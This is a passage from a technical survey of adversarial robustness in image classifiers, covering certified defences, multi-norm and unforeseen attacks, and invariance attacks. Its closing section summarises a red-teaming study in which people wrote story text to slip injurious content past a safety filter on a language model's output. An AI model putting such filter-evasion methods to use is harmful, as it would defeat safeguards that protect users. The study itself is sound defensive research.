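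For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. The second measure gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network's class regions had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, while each class of photographs again had about 20.

A region that extends in nearly every direction should pass close to any image. To make this precise, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the region with an ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. If the ellipsoid's centre and the starting image are both random points, the expected squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is about

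$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, and each of them adds a sixth. For D = 3,072, they put the squared distance at about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for one that extends in every direction. Two random images are 512 apart on the same scale. The trend is clear, but the toy model does not explain attacks of the usual size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

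They then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have class regions that were lower-dimensional and farther from random images. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. In their lowest-dimensional classes, with ratios of 80 to 140, some samples generated from noise looked recognisably like a deer, a dog or a horse.

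This correlation does not show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. None of the 18 networks was trained to have smaller class regions, so adversarial training may produce robustness and lower dimension separately. The sampling method also creates part of the correlation, because the measured dimension partly reflects how much an attacker has to change an input. An ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change to random noise, so its samples stay almost as varied as the noise, and their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. A robust network requires large changes, which leave the samples more alike.

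Dimension also doesn't always predict robustness. One network in the set had 43.2% robust accuracy even though the participation ratio of its frog region was 3,016, nearly as high as an ordinary network's.

Earlier work by two of the same researchers found the opposite correlation for a different kind of robustness. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random slices through the space of images and looked for the smallest slice that reliably contained an image the network assigned to a given class with at least 50% probability. If a small slice is enough, the class region has a high dimension. By this measure, wider networks and networks trained on more data had higher-dimensional regions, and higher dimension went with better resistance to random noise and other common image corruptions. Combining several networks was an exception,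 since it raised accuracy but lowered the dimension. Both papers' results can be right, because they used different measures and random noise is much weaker than a deliberate attack. But together they make it unlikely that a lower dimension is good for robustness in general.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

In all these explanations, training for clean accuracy does little to make a network robust. It rewards any pattern that predicts the label, allows overlaps that seldom matter on ordinary images, and places almost no limit on how the network classifies noise. The explanations differ on what robustness would require. It would require accepting lower accuracy if fragile patterns carry information found nowhere else, using more parameters if superposition is the cause, and training on more data if Prach and Lampert are right. Salvatore and colleagues' explanation implies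 a need for a training method that shrinks the class regions, but does not by itself imply any loss of accuracy.

Results from the relabelled dataset can't show whether fragile patterns or superposition is the right explanation. Gorton and Lewis suggested that the attack's changes activate useful features through the features' overlaps, so a second network with similar overlaps can learn from those changes. Stevinson and colleagues added that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. Ilyas and colleagues instead treat fragility as a property of the pattern in the data.

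To test whether superposition or fragile patterns in the data are the main cause of vulnerability, researchers could train networks that differ only in how much their features overlap, using the same photographs and no adversarial examples. If superposition is the main cause, the network with little overlap should resist adaptive attacks and keep its clean accuracy. If fragile patterns are the main cause, it should remain vulnerable, because those patterns would still be in the data and still help it classify. The reverse test would train narrow networks on images with the fragile patterns removed. If superposition is the main cause, these networks should still be vulnerable. The obstacle is that there is no way to control overlap throughout a real image network.

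Salvatore and colleagues' hypothesis may be easier to test. Researchers could train a network in the ordinary way, with an added penalty on the dimension of its class regions, and then attack it. If the dimension fell but robust accuracy did not rise, low dimension would be a by-product of robustness and not its cause.

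## Classifiers with proved robustness

Certified accuracy is based on a proof for each picture, unlike a score from testing with attacks. Exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, so practical methods either build a classifier that is easy to reason about or compute a conservative bound. Such a bound may fail to certify a picture that is safe.

### A vote over noisy copies

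Randomised smoothing can give any classifier a guarantee. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, has the original classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far this answer can be trusted. If a noisy copy gets the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change shorter than R in the L2 norm alters the vote, where

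$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced these votes, meaning the one whose top label loses the most votes when an attacker shifts the picture. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with the picture, and the old and new clouds overlap. The worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the original cloud. A shift of length 0.5 is one standard deviation, so it leaves the new centre 1.33 standard deviations from the boundary and the top label with 91% of the votes. The label's share falls to half only when the shift reaches 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16. The argument holds for any network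 of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because this worst classifier fails just beyond R.

Adding more noise increases the certified radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.

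Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, typically 10,000 to 100,000 per picture. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and a given certificate usually has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

### Limits for pixel-by-pixel budgets

An L2 guarantee also covers some L-infinity attacks. If each of an image's d values changes by at most ε, the total change has L2 length at most ε√d, so an L2 radius of R protects against any L-infinity change up to R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so the radius of 1.16 covers L-infinity changes up to about 5/255. For an ImageNet image, √d is about 388, and the same radius covers less than 1/255.

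Certifying robustness to the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an L2 radius of 6.1. With p_A = 0.99, that radius requires noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, more than twice the range from black to full brightness.

Three papers suggest that a different kind of noise would not help much. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise that guarantees L-infinity robustness for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of at least a constant times ε√d on 99% of the pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that, among methods that add independent noise of the same kind to each pixel, the guarantee from Gaussian noise scales with d about as well as possible. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing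 of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that for large d, no method that uses only the label frequencies can certify a useful share of inputs once the budget exceeds a constant times 1/√d. The value of 1/√d is 4.6/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.7/255 for ImageNet.

These limits apply to a method of proof. A smoothed classifier may well resist larger L-infinity changes than its certificate covers, and a proof that used more knowledge of the base classifier might show this. The dependence on d is also less severe when the extra dimensions come from higher resolution because, as Cohen and colleagues pointed out, a larger version of the same picture stays recognisable under heavier noise. If the tolerable noise doubles when the width and height double, R doubles along with √d, and the L-infinity guarantee stays the same. But ImageNet classifiers are far from tolerating noise of 2.6, since clean accuracy had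 already fallen to 44% at 1.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so early smoothing methods trained special classifiers to handle them. Denoised smoothing instead removes the noise from each noisy copy and passes the result to a standard classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a published diffusion model as the denoiser, since diffusion models learn to remove this kind of noise. Its ImageNet system required no new training.

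Carlini and colleagues removed the noise in one step instead of many small ones, using the model's best estimate of the clean picture. This was faster and gave higher accuracy. They suggested that the first step already has all the information about the original, so later steps can only lose some of it by adding fresh noise.

At an L2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose to 71.1%, compared with 57% for the best earlier method and 33% for denoised smoothing with a denoiser built for the purpose. Clean accuracy was 82.8%, about six points below the 88.6% that the same classifier reached without smoothing. Some of the improvement came from the classifier, which had been trained on extra data. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was only 13.1%, lower than for several earlier methods.

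Certification is slow. On CIFAR-10, the system processed 825 noisy copies a second on one graphics processor. At that rate, certifying a single picture with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set takes two weeks.

Later work has improved on these results. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that the denoiser estimates the added noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives images slightly different from those it was trained on. Training the classifier to handle these errors raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) allows the noise level to vary from image to image.

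### Pushing a box through the network

Other methods leave out the noise and bound the network's output directly. The simplest is interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest values each unit could take. It suits L-infinity budgets because the set of allowed pictures is a box with one interval per pixel value.

For example, a network receives two inputs, 0.6 and 0.15, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The first input can then range from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 0.05 to 0.25. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, then replaces any negative result with zero (ReLU). The second layer subtracts the difference from the sum, and the network outputs "cat" if the result is positive.

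| Quantity | Interval from the method | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the inputs | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Difference of the inputs | 0.25 to 0.65 | 0.25 to 0.65 |
| Sum minus difference | −0.10 to 0.70 | 0.10 to 0.50 |

The network always outputs "cat" within the budget, but the method cannot prove it. The method gets −0.10 by combining the lowest sum with the highest difference. These can never occur together, because the lowest sum requires a first input of 0.5 and the highest difference requires one of 0.7. The first input cancels out of the result, but the method does not track where each value in its intervals came from. The final interval is twice as wide as it should be after only two layers. In a deep network, the excess can build up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

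Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, got round this by training networks to give the right answer even at the worst end of the computed intervals. The networks adapted so that the intervals became tight. Oddly, training with more precise bounds usually gives worse results. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work that attributes this to discontinuities in those bounds, which make the loss hard to minimise.

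The best recent methods combine the interval loss with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" network on attacked images. They then train a "student" on attacked images to match the teacher's probabilities for the clean versions, with the interval loss as a second term. After training, a slower and more precise program tries to certify each image. It splits the problem into cases according to which ReLU units are switched on, bounds each case, and keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, allowed it ten minutes per image.

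### Networks that cannot stretch a change

A third approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can magnify any change to its input. Suppose the constant is L and the top class leads the runner-up by a margin m. A change of length r moves the list of scores by at most Lr, which can reduce the margin by at most √2 Lr, so the answer is safe within an L2 radius of

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

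With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 for cat and 0.4 for dog, the certified radius is 0.35. The network computes these scores anyway, so the certificate takes one forward pass and no sampling.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness if L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows a CIFAR-10 picture on which an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to erase that margin. On the same picture, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a guaranteed radius of 0.24.

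Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on L, but the bound is often very loose. If each of ten layers can double some change, the product is 1,024, even if no single change is doubled by all ten. The usual remedy is to build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any lengths. Each layer then has a constant of exactly 1, so the product is also 1.

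Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, which long kept these networks small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) updated each matrix by a small rotation, so it stayed orthogonal apart from tiny errors that they corrected once per pass through the data. They also replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with a step that shifts some of the features by one position. They proved that a convolution applied to one channel preserves all lengths only if it is a shift, possibly with its sign reversed. With these changes they trained networks of up to 2 billion parameters.

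Larger networks did better when there was enough data. With generated images added to CIFAR-10, doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 88.2% to 92.7% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 79.2% to 81.7%. Without the generated images, enlarging the network beyond 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. This agrees with the law of robustness and with Prach and Lampert's emphasis on data. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) suggests that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so training can focus on making the boundary robust.

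Transformers are a poor fit for this approach because their attention layers multiply the input by itself and so have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

### Certified scores and clean accuracy

The table compares leading certified results. The smoothing results are from Carlini and colleagues.

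| Dataset and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.25 | Smoothing with a diffusion model | 91.2% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion model | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 2/255 | Interval training, Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% |
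| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | Interval training, Melis and colleagues | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet, L2, 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, L2, 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion model | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, L2, 1 | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, L2, 1 | Smoothing with a diffusion model | 77.1% | 54.3% |

Smoothing is far ahead on ImageNet, and extra data does not explain all of its lead. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 system, which used no extra data, had 57% clean accuracy and 37% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, both well above those of the 2-billion-parameter Lipschitz network. Hu and colleagues object that even a small chance of a false certificate is unacceptable where security is critical, but on present evidence, removing that chance greatly reduces accuracy.

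Smoothing also does well at small L-infinity budgets, despite the barriers. An L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 covers every L-infinity change up to 2.3/255, so the smoothed classifier has at least 65.5% certified accuracy at 2/255. That is about the same as the best interval-trained network, and its clean accuracy is 12 points higher, though the smoothed classifier had extra training data. This approach no longer works at 8/255, which requires a radius of 1.74, because the classifier certifies only 35.5% of images even at a radius of 1.

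At that budget, the highest certified score comes from SortNet, a network built for L-infinity changes that sorts values internally. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that standard Lipschitz networks cannot represent some functions that are robust in this norm, and proposes SortNet as a remedy. SortNet certified 40.4% of CIFAR-10 test images, with 54.8% clean accuracy. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) used generated images to raise the certified figure to 41.8%, still far below the record of 75.0% measured by testing against attacks.

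Smoothing at the usual noise levels can't certify any ImageNet predictions at 4/255, where the leading model keeps 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies of a picture got the same label, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would guarantee a radius of only about 3.2, roughly half the radius needed. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma certified 14.1% at 1/255, with 28.6% clean accuracy.

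### Loose proofs or fragile networks

A low certified score can mean that the network is fragile or that the proof is too weak to show its robustness. Running attacks on the same network helps tell these apart, because its true robust accuracy lies between its certified score and its accuracy under attack. Melis and colleagues did this for a teacher and a student with the same small architecture. The table also includes Wu and colleagues' record-setting transformer for comparison.

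| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record transformer, adversarially trained | 95.8% | 75.0% | Not reported |
| Teacher, adversarially trained | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| Student, trained for certification | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The student's robust accuracy is between 35.8% and 36.7%, so a perfect verifier would raise the proved figure by less than a percentage point. For the teacher, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and De Palma got the same result for a similar teacher on 500 images. AutoAttack also failed on about 42% of images, so most of the teacher's missing certificates on those images are probably due to the limits of the proof.

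Both explanations are right, but for different networks. Current proof methods cannot handle the most robust networks, and the networks they can handle really are less robust. Of the 39 points between the record and the student's certified score, 33 are the difference between the two adversarially trained networks, which differ in size, design and training data. Training for certification accounts for about 5 more and also lowers clean accuracy by 20 points.

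The worked example suggests why interval training reduces accuracy so much. A network that adds and then subtracts the same quantity gets loose intervals, so interval training discourages cancellation. But networks use cancellation to compare one part of a picture with another.

Bigger networks and more data will not easily recover the 33 points. Generated images added only 1.4 points to SortNet's certified accuracy, but they seem to have added about 15 points to the attack-tested accuracy of one standard WideResNet. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this budget. But a low certified score is weak evidence that the task itself forces a trade-off, because the same architecture withstands more attacks and classifies clean images far better when its robustness doesn't have to be proved.

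### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Experimenters can catch such errors on test pictures because they have the correct labels, which users don't have for new pictures.

The program that issues certificates can also contain errors. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one published certifier found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the code certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images to perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.58, although attacks within that limit succeeded. A common method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large.

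Even a flawless certificate covers only the stated budget. A proof at 8/255 does not rule out an error when one pixel moves by 9/255, when someone rotates the picture slightly, or when a sticker covers one corner. The L2 budget of 36/255, at which Lipschitz networks score best, is also narrow, since changing a single pixel value from black to full brightness is a change about seven times that size.

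## Attacks beyond the perturbations a model was trained on

Adversarial training trains a network against one kind of perturbation, but an attacker can use another. The smallest extension of the usual threat model lets the attacker choose between two kinds of perturbation, each bounded in a different norm.

### Several norms at once

The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes to an image, so an L1 budget suits an attacker who alters a few pixels heavily. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L1 budget of 7.84 allows an attacker to raise seven of the 3,072 values from zero to full brightness. Changing every value by 4/255 would be far less visible, but its L1 norm is 48, about six times that budget.

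Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that on some tasks no classifier can resist both L-infinity and L1 changes. They used a task from Tsipras and colleagues that has one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can reverse the averages of the weak features but not the reliable feature. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can reverse the reliable feature but can shift the sum of the weak features, which averages 300, by at most 2. A classifier can therefore resist either attacker alone by relying on the features that attacker cannot reverse.

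The classifier cannot resist both attackers, because they can produce the same inputs. Suppose the L-infinity attacker takes inputs with label +1 and reverses the weak features. The reliable feature is still +1 in 95% of them, and the weak features now average −0.03. If the L1 attacker takes inputs with label −1 and reverses the reliable feature, the results have the same distribution. Whichever label the classifier gives such an input, it will be wrong for one attacker's inputs. The classifier's error, averaged over both attackers, is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved a slightly weaker result for L-infinity changes paired with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the reliable feature among the weak ones.

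They acknowledged that real data are much more complicated than this task, and measured the conflict on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 4/255 in the L-infinity norm and 7.84 in the L1 norm. They also used rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. To train one network against two kinds of attack, they applied both to each training image and trained on the version that raised the loss more.

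| Network trained against | Accuracy if the attacker picks L-infinity or L1 | Accuracy if the attacker picks L-infinity or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity changes only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| L1 changes only | 53.1% | Not reported |
| Rotations and shifts only | Not reported | 0.0% |
| Both kinds in the column | 61.1% | 65.7% |

The network in the first row kept 71.0% accuracy against L-infinity changes alone, so its robustness hardly extended to other attacks. Training against both kinds recovered most of the loss. The networks trained against one kind of attack reached 71.0% and 66.2% against their own attacks. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, a single network could have reached 66.2% against an attacker who could choose either kind. The jointly trained network fell five points short of that. The two therefore conflict on CIFAR-10, but much less than in the theorem,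 at least for these budgets. Some of the conflict may come from a shortage of data, since the jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images.

An attacker can also combine two kinds of change, using part of each budget. This reduced the accuracy of the last network in the right-hand column from 65.7% to 56.0%, although it had trained against both kinds separately. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

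On MNIST, joint training against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks produced gradient masking. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in a digit image are black, and an L-infinity attacker cannot raise them past the threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can, but the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD does not find these perturbations. Gradient-free attacks found them and cut accuracy to about 50%.

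*Auto-ART* (2026) suggests that leading robust models have the same weakness. It tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's L-infinity leaderboard. Their accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst norm than under L-infinity attacks alone, and L1 attacks consistently did the most damage. The ten models average about 64% on the leaderboard, so this is a drop to roughly 40%. (The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the detailed results put that gap at 11.2.)

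The exact figure means little, because it depends on which L1 budget the tester chooses to compare with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and there is no natural conversion between the two. The L1 test also used a single attack from 2018, and a stronger one would probably have lowered the scores further. These models were trained only against L-infinity changes, so the result does not show how robust joint training could make them. *Auto-ART* also cites a 2023 benchmark by Sihui Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose among all of them, the models did worse than random guessing.

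### Changes that the defender did not foresee

Joint training requires the defender to know which attacks to prepare for. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark for defences that lack this knowledge. The 2023 version tests ImageNet classifiers on eight attacks that the defender may not use in training. One attack covers the image with rings like wood grain, another adds snowflakes, and others warp the image, lower its resolution in places or overlay coloured polygons.

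Each attack has settings, such as the brightness of every snowflake. The attacker uses PGD to adjust these settings, within a budget, instead of the pixels. This search is essential to the test. In one comparison, trying up to 1,000 random settings per image left accuracy at 74.1%, but following the gradient reduced it to 7.2%. A network can therefore do well on images with ordinary snow and still fail when an attacker optimizes the snow.

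The benchmark's main score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength. The table also lists each model's lowest accuracy under any single attack.

| ImageNet model | Clean accuracy | PGD at 4/255 | Average over eight unforeseen attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large transformer, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
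| Transformer trained at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |

Adversarial training improves accuracy on attacks it did not include, but it lowers clean accuracy by more. With L2 training, the ResNet-50 lost 20 points of clean accuracy and gained 12 points on the unforeseen attacks. With L-infinity training, it lost nearly 22 points and gained 8. The last column is more relevant to whether a model can resist all attacks, because an attacker who knows the model would choose the attack that works best. No model in the table keeps more than 14.2% accuracy against such an attacker.

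The top score, DINOv2's 27.7% against the eight unforeseen attacks, may also be too high. DINOv2 was first trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, and it seemed somewhat resistant to pixel changes under PGD although nobody had trained it for that. Kaufmann and colleagues then ran the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, which reduced its accuracy to 0% even at a budget of 2/255. The same attacks lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 only from 38.9% to 33.8% at a budget of 4/255. PGD had evidently failed on DINOv2 because of the model's gradients, and the eight unforeseen attacks also use PGD.

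Progress in ordinary image recognition has improved scores on the unforeseen attacks without any adversarial training, but it has not improved robustness to small pixel changes. A ConvNeXt network with 198 million parameters scored 10.6% on the unforeseen attacks. Its successor, which was the same size but had extra pre-training, scored 19.1% with slightly higher clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, more data again reduced the trade-off. An ordinary network had 95.8% clean accuracy and 7.4% accuracy on a similar set of unforeseen attacks. A network adversarially trained on 50 million synthetic images with an L2 budget of 0.5 had 95.2% clean accuracy and 51.2% accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy was only 0.6 points lower, though an undefended network trained on the same images might have had higher clean accuracy than the ordinary one. Combining adversarial training with PixMix, which blends training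 images with patterns such as fractals, raised clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4% and accuracy under attack from 37.3% to 45.1%.

People found the altered ImageNet pictures only slightly harder than the originals. The majority vote of four raters was correct on 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the clean ones. The comparison with networks favours people, who chose from a short list of labels and were told that one was correct, whereas the networks chose among 1,000 classes. The attacks were also designed to fool networks. But the gap of more than 60 points between people and networks is too large for the easier format alone to explain. Most of the attacked images are still recognisable, and a model that saw them as people do would classify most of them correctly.

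### Small changes that alter the correct answer

So far the attacker has tried to change a model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. In an invariance attack, the attacker instead makes a small change that alters what the picture shows but not the model's answer. For example, changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a network trained to ignore changes of that size still answers 3.

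*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that no perturbation budget removes both kinds of error. In one example, the bird in an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch was replaced with a pineapple, a change of L2 length 19. Random noise of the same length, spread over the whole photograph, is hardly visible. A budget of 25, meant to make the network tolerate noise of that length, also covers the pineapple, so the training objective requires the network to call the pineapple a goldfinch. A budget of 18 excludes the pineapple but gives no protection against noise of length 25.

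The general argument starts from the smallest change that gives an image a different correct label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\big\{\,\|\Delta\| \;:\; \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\,\big\}.$$

Here O is the label people would assign, y is the original label, and ⊥ marks images people cannot recognise. For natural photographs, some images farther from x than ε*(x) still have the label y. A model can be robust within a budget smaller than ε*(x) and still misclassify those images, but it can be robust within a larger budget only by misclassifying the nearest image of another class. The threshold also varies between images. It is low when the object is small, since a small change can cover the object, so a budget that is safe for a whole dataset must be far below the threshold for most of its images.

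A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve the problem. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

This argument is about defining robustness by a perturbation budget. A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither kind of error, so the argument does not show that every classifier must make one or the other. But such a classifier would fail a benchmark whose budget is large enough to change the correct answer. The invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' human trial show this problem at a budget of 8/255.

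To test existing defences, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit and searched the MNIST training set for the closest digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts. They then altered the test digit to bring it as close to that digit as the budget allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label. With an L-infinity budget of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of digits and the handmade changes on 88%.

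One of the networks they tested had a proof of 87% robust accuracy at that budget.

| Digits shown to the certified network | Agreement with the original label | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered automatically, budget 0.4 | 96% | 63% |
| 50 altered by hand, budget 0.4 | Not reported | 12% |

The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label on pictures where that label no longer applied. Undefended networks made this mistake less often. On automatically altered digits that people saw as a different digit, an ordinary network matched people's labels 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a robust network called Binary-ABS. These figures rest on a few dozen digits, but all the defended networks did worse than the ordinary one, and training against larger perturbations lowered their accuracy further.

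The certified network's clean accuracy did not reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred, upright and cleaned up, so the test set contains few of the borderline shapes that an attacker can draw. On such data, a feature can predict the label well without defining it. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the correct answer is the sign of one feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, always +1 or −1, matches that sign 99% of the time in the cleaned-up dataset. A classifier that uses only the second feature has 99% clean accuracy and 99% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99, yet a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature reverses the correct answer without changing the classifier's output.

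Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made networks' labels match people's more often, because features that depended on tidy data became less useful. The labels of networks trained against large perturbation budgets still matched people's less often than those of an undefended network. Researchers have not tested colour photographs as thoroughly, because no network is robust to large changes to them. But Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10 and changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. Training at budgets like 32/255, which some researchers have tried, probably makes networks insensitive to real differences between objects.

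### Inputs without a budget

Removing the perturbation limit avoids this problem, because people then decide the correct answer for every input. The bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018 does this, and its rules also require every new defence to withstand all previously submitted attacks.

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: small L-infinity changes, small L2 changes, and rotations with shifts. They scored each model on the 80% of images it was most confident about. The table shows some results from Brown and colleagues' public scoreboard.

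| Model | Clean | Rotation and shift | L-infinity attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network pre-trained on ImageNet (2018) | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADES entry (January 2019) | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last entry resisted all three attacks with no loss of clean accuracy by this measure. The result is limited because the task has only two very different classes, a fifth of the images do not count, and the attacks were known in advance. Brown and colleagues had warned that defences tailored to the warm-up might not withstand anything else. The full contest would have been a more meaningful test, but the scoreboard still lists it as in preparation, so no defence has faced it.

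*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes an attempt to make failures extremely rare by training a text classifier on attacks written by hand. A language model continued short stories, and the classifier filtered out continuations that described injuries. People tried to write passages in which someone was injured but that the classifier would accept, with no limit on how the text could differ from the training data. The team retrained the classifier on the successful passages and on automatic paraphrases of them, then repeated the process. In later rounds, a software tool helped the attackers revise their text.

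The team could set the filter to reject anything slightly suspicious without significantly reducing the quality of the stories, and adversarial training did not make the classifier worse on ordinary data. Even before that training, filtering reduced the share of injurious continuations on ordinary prompts from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Such a filter has an advantage over an image classifier, because after a false alarm the language model only has to write another continuation.

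Adversarial training made the classifier only modestly more robust. It raised the average time that people needed to find a failure from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool, and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. People could still find failures, so the near-perfect result on ordinary prompts was a poor guide to how the classifier would do against someone looking for its mistakes.

### Cameras on vehicles and filters on language models

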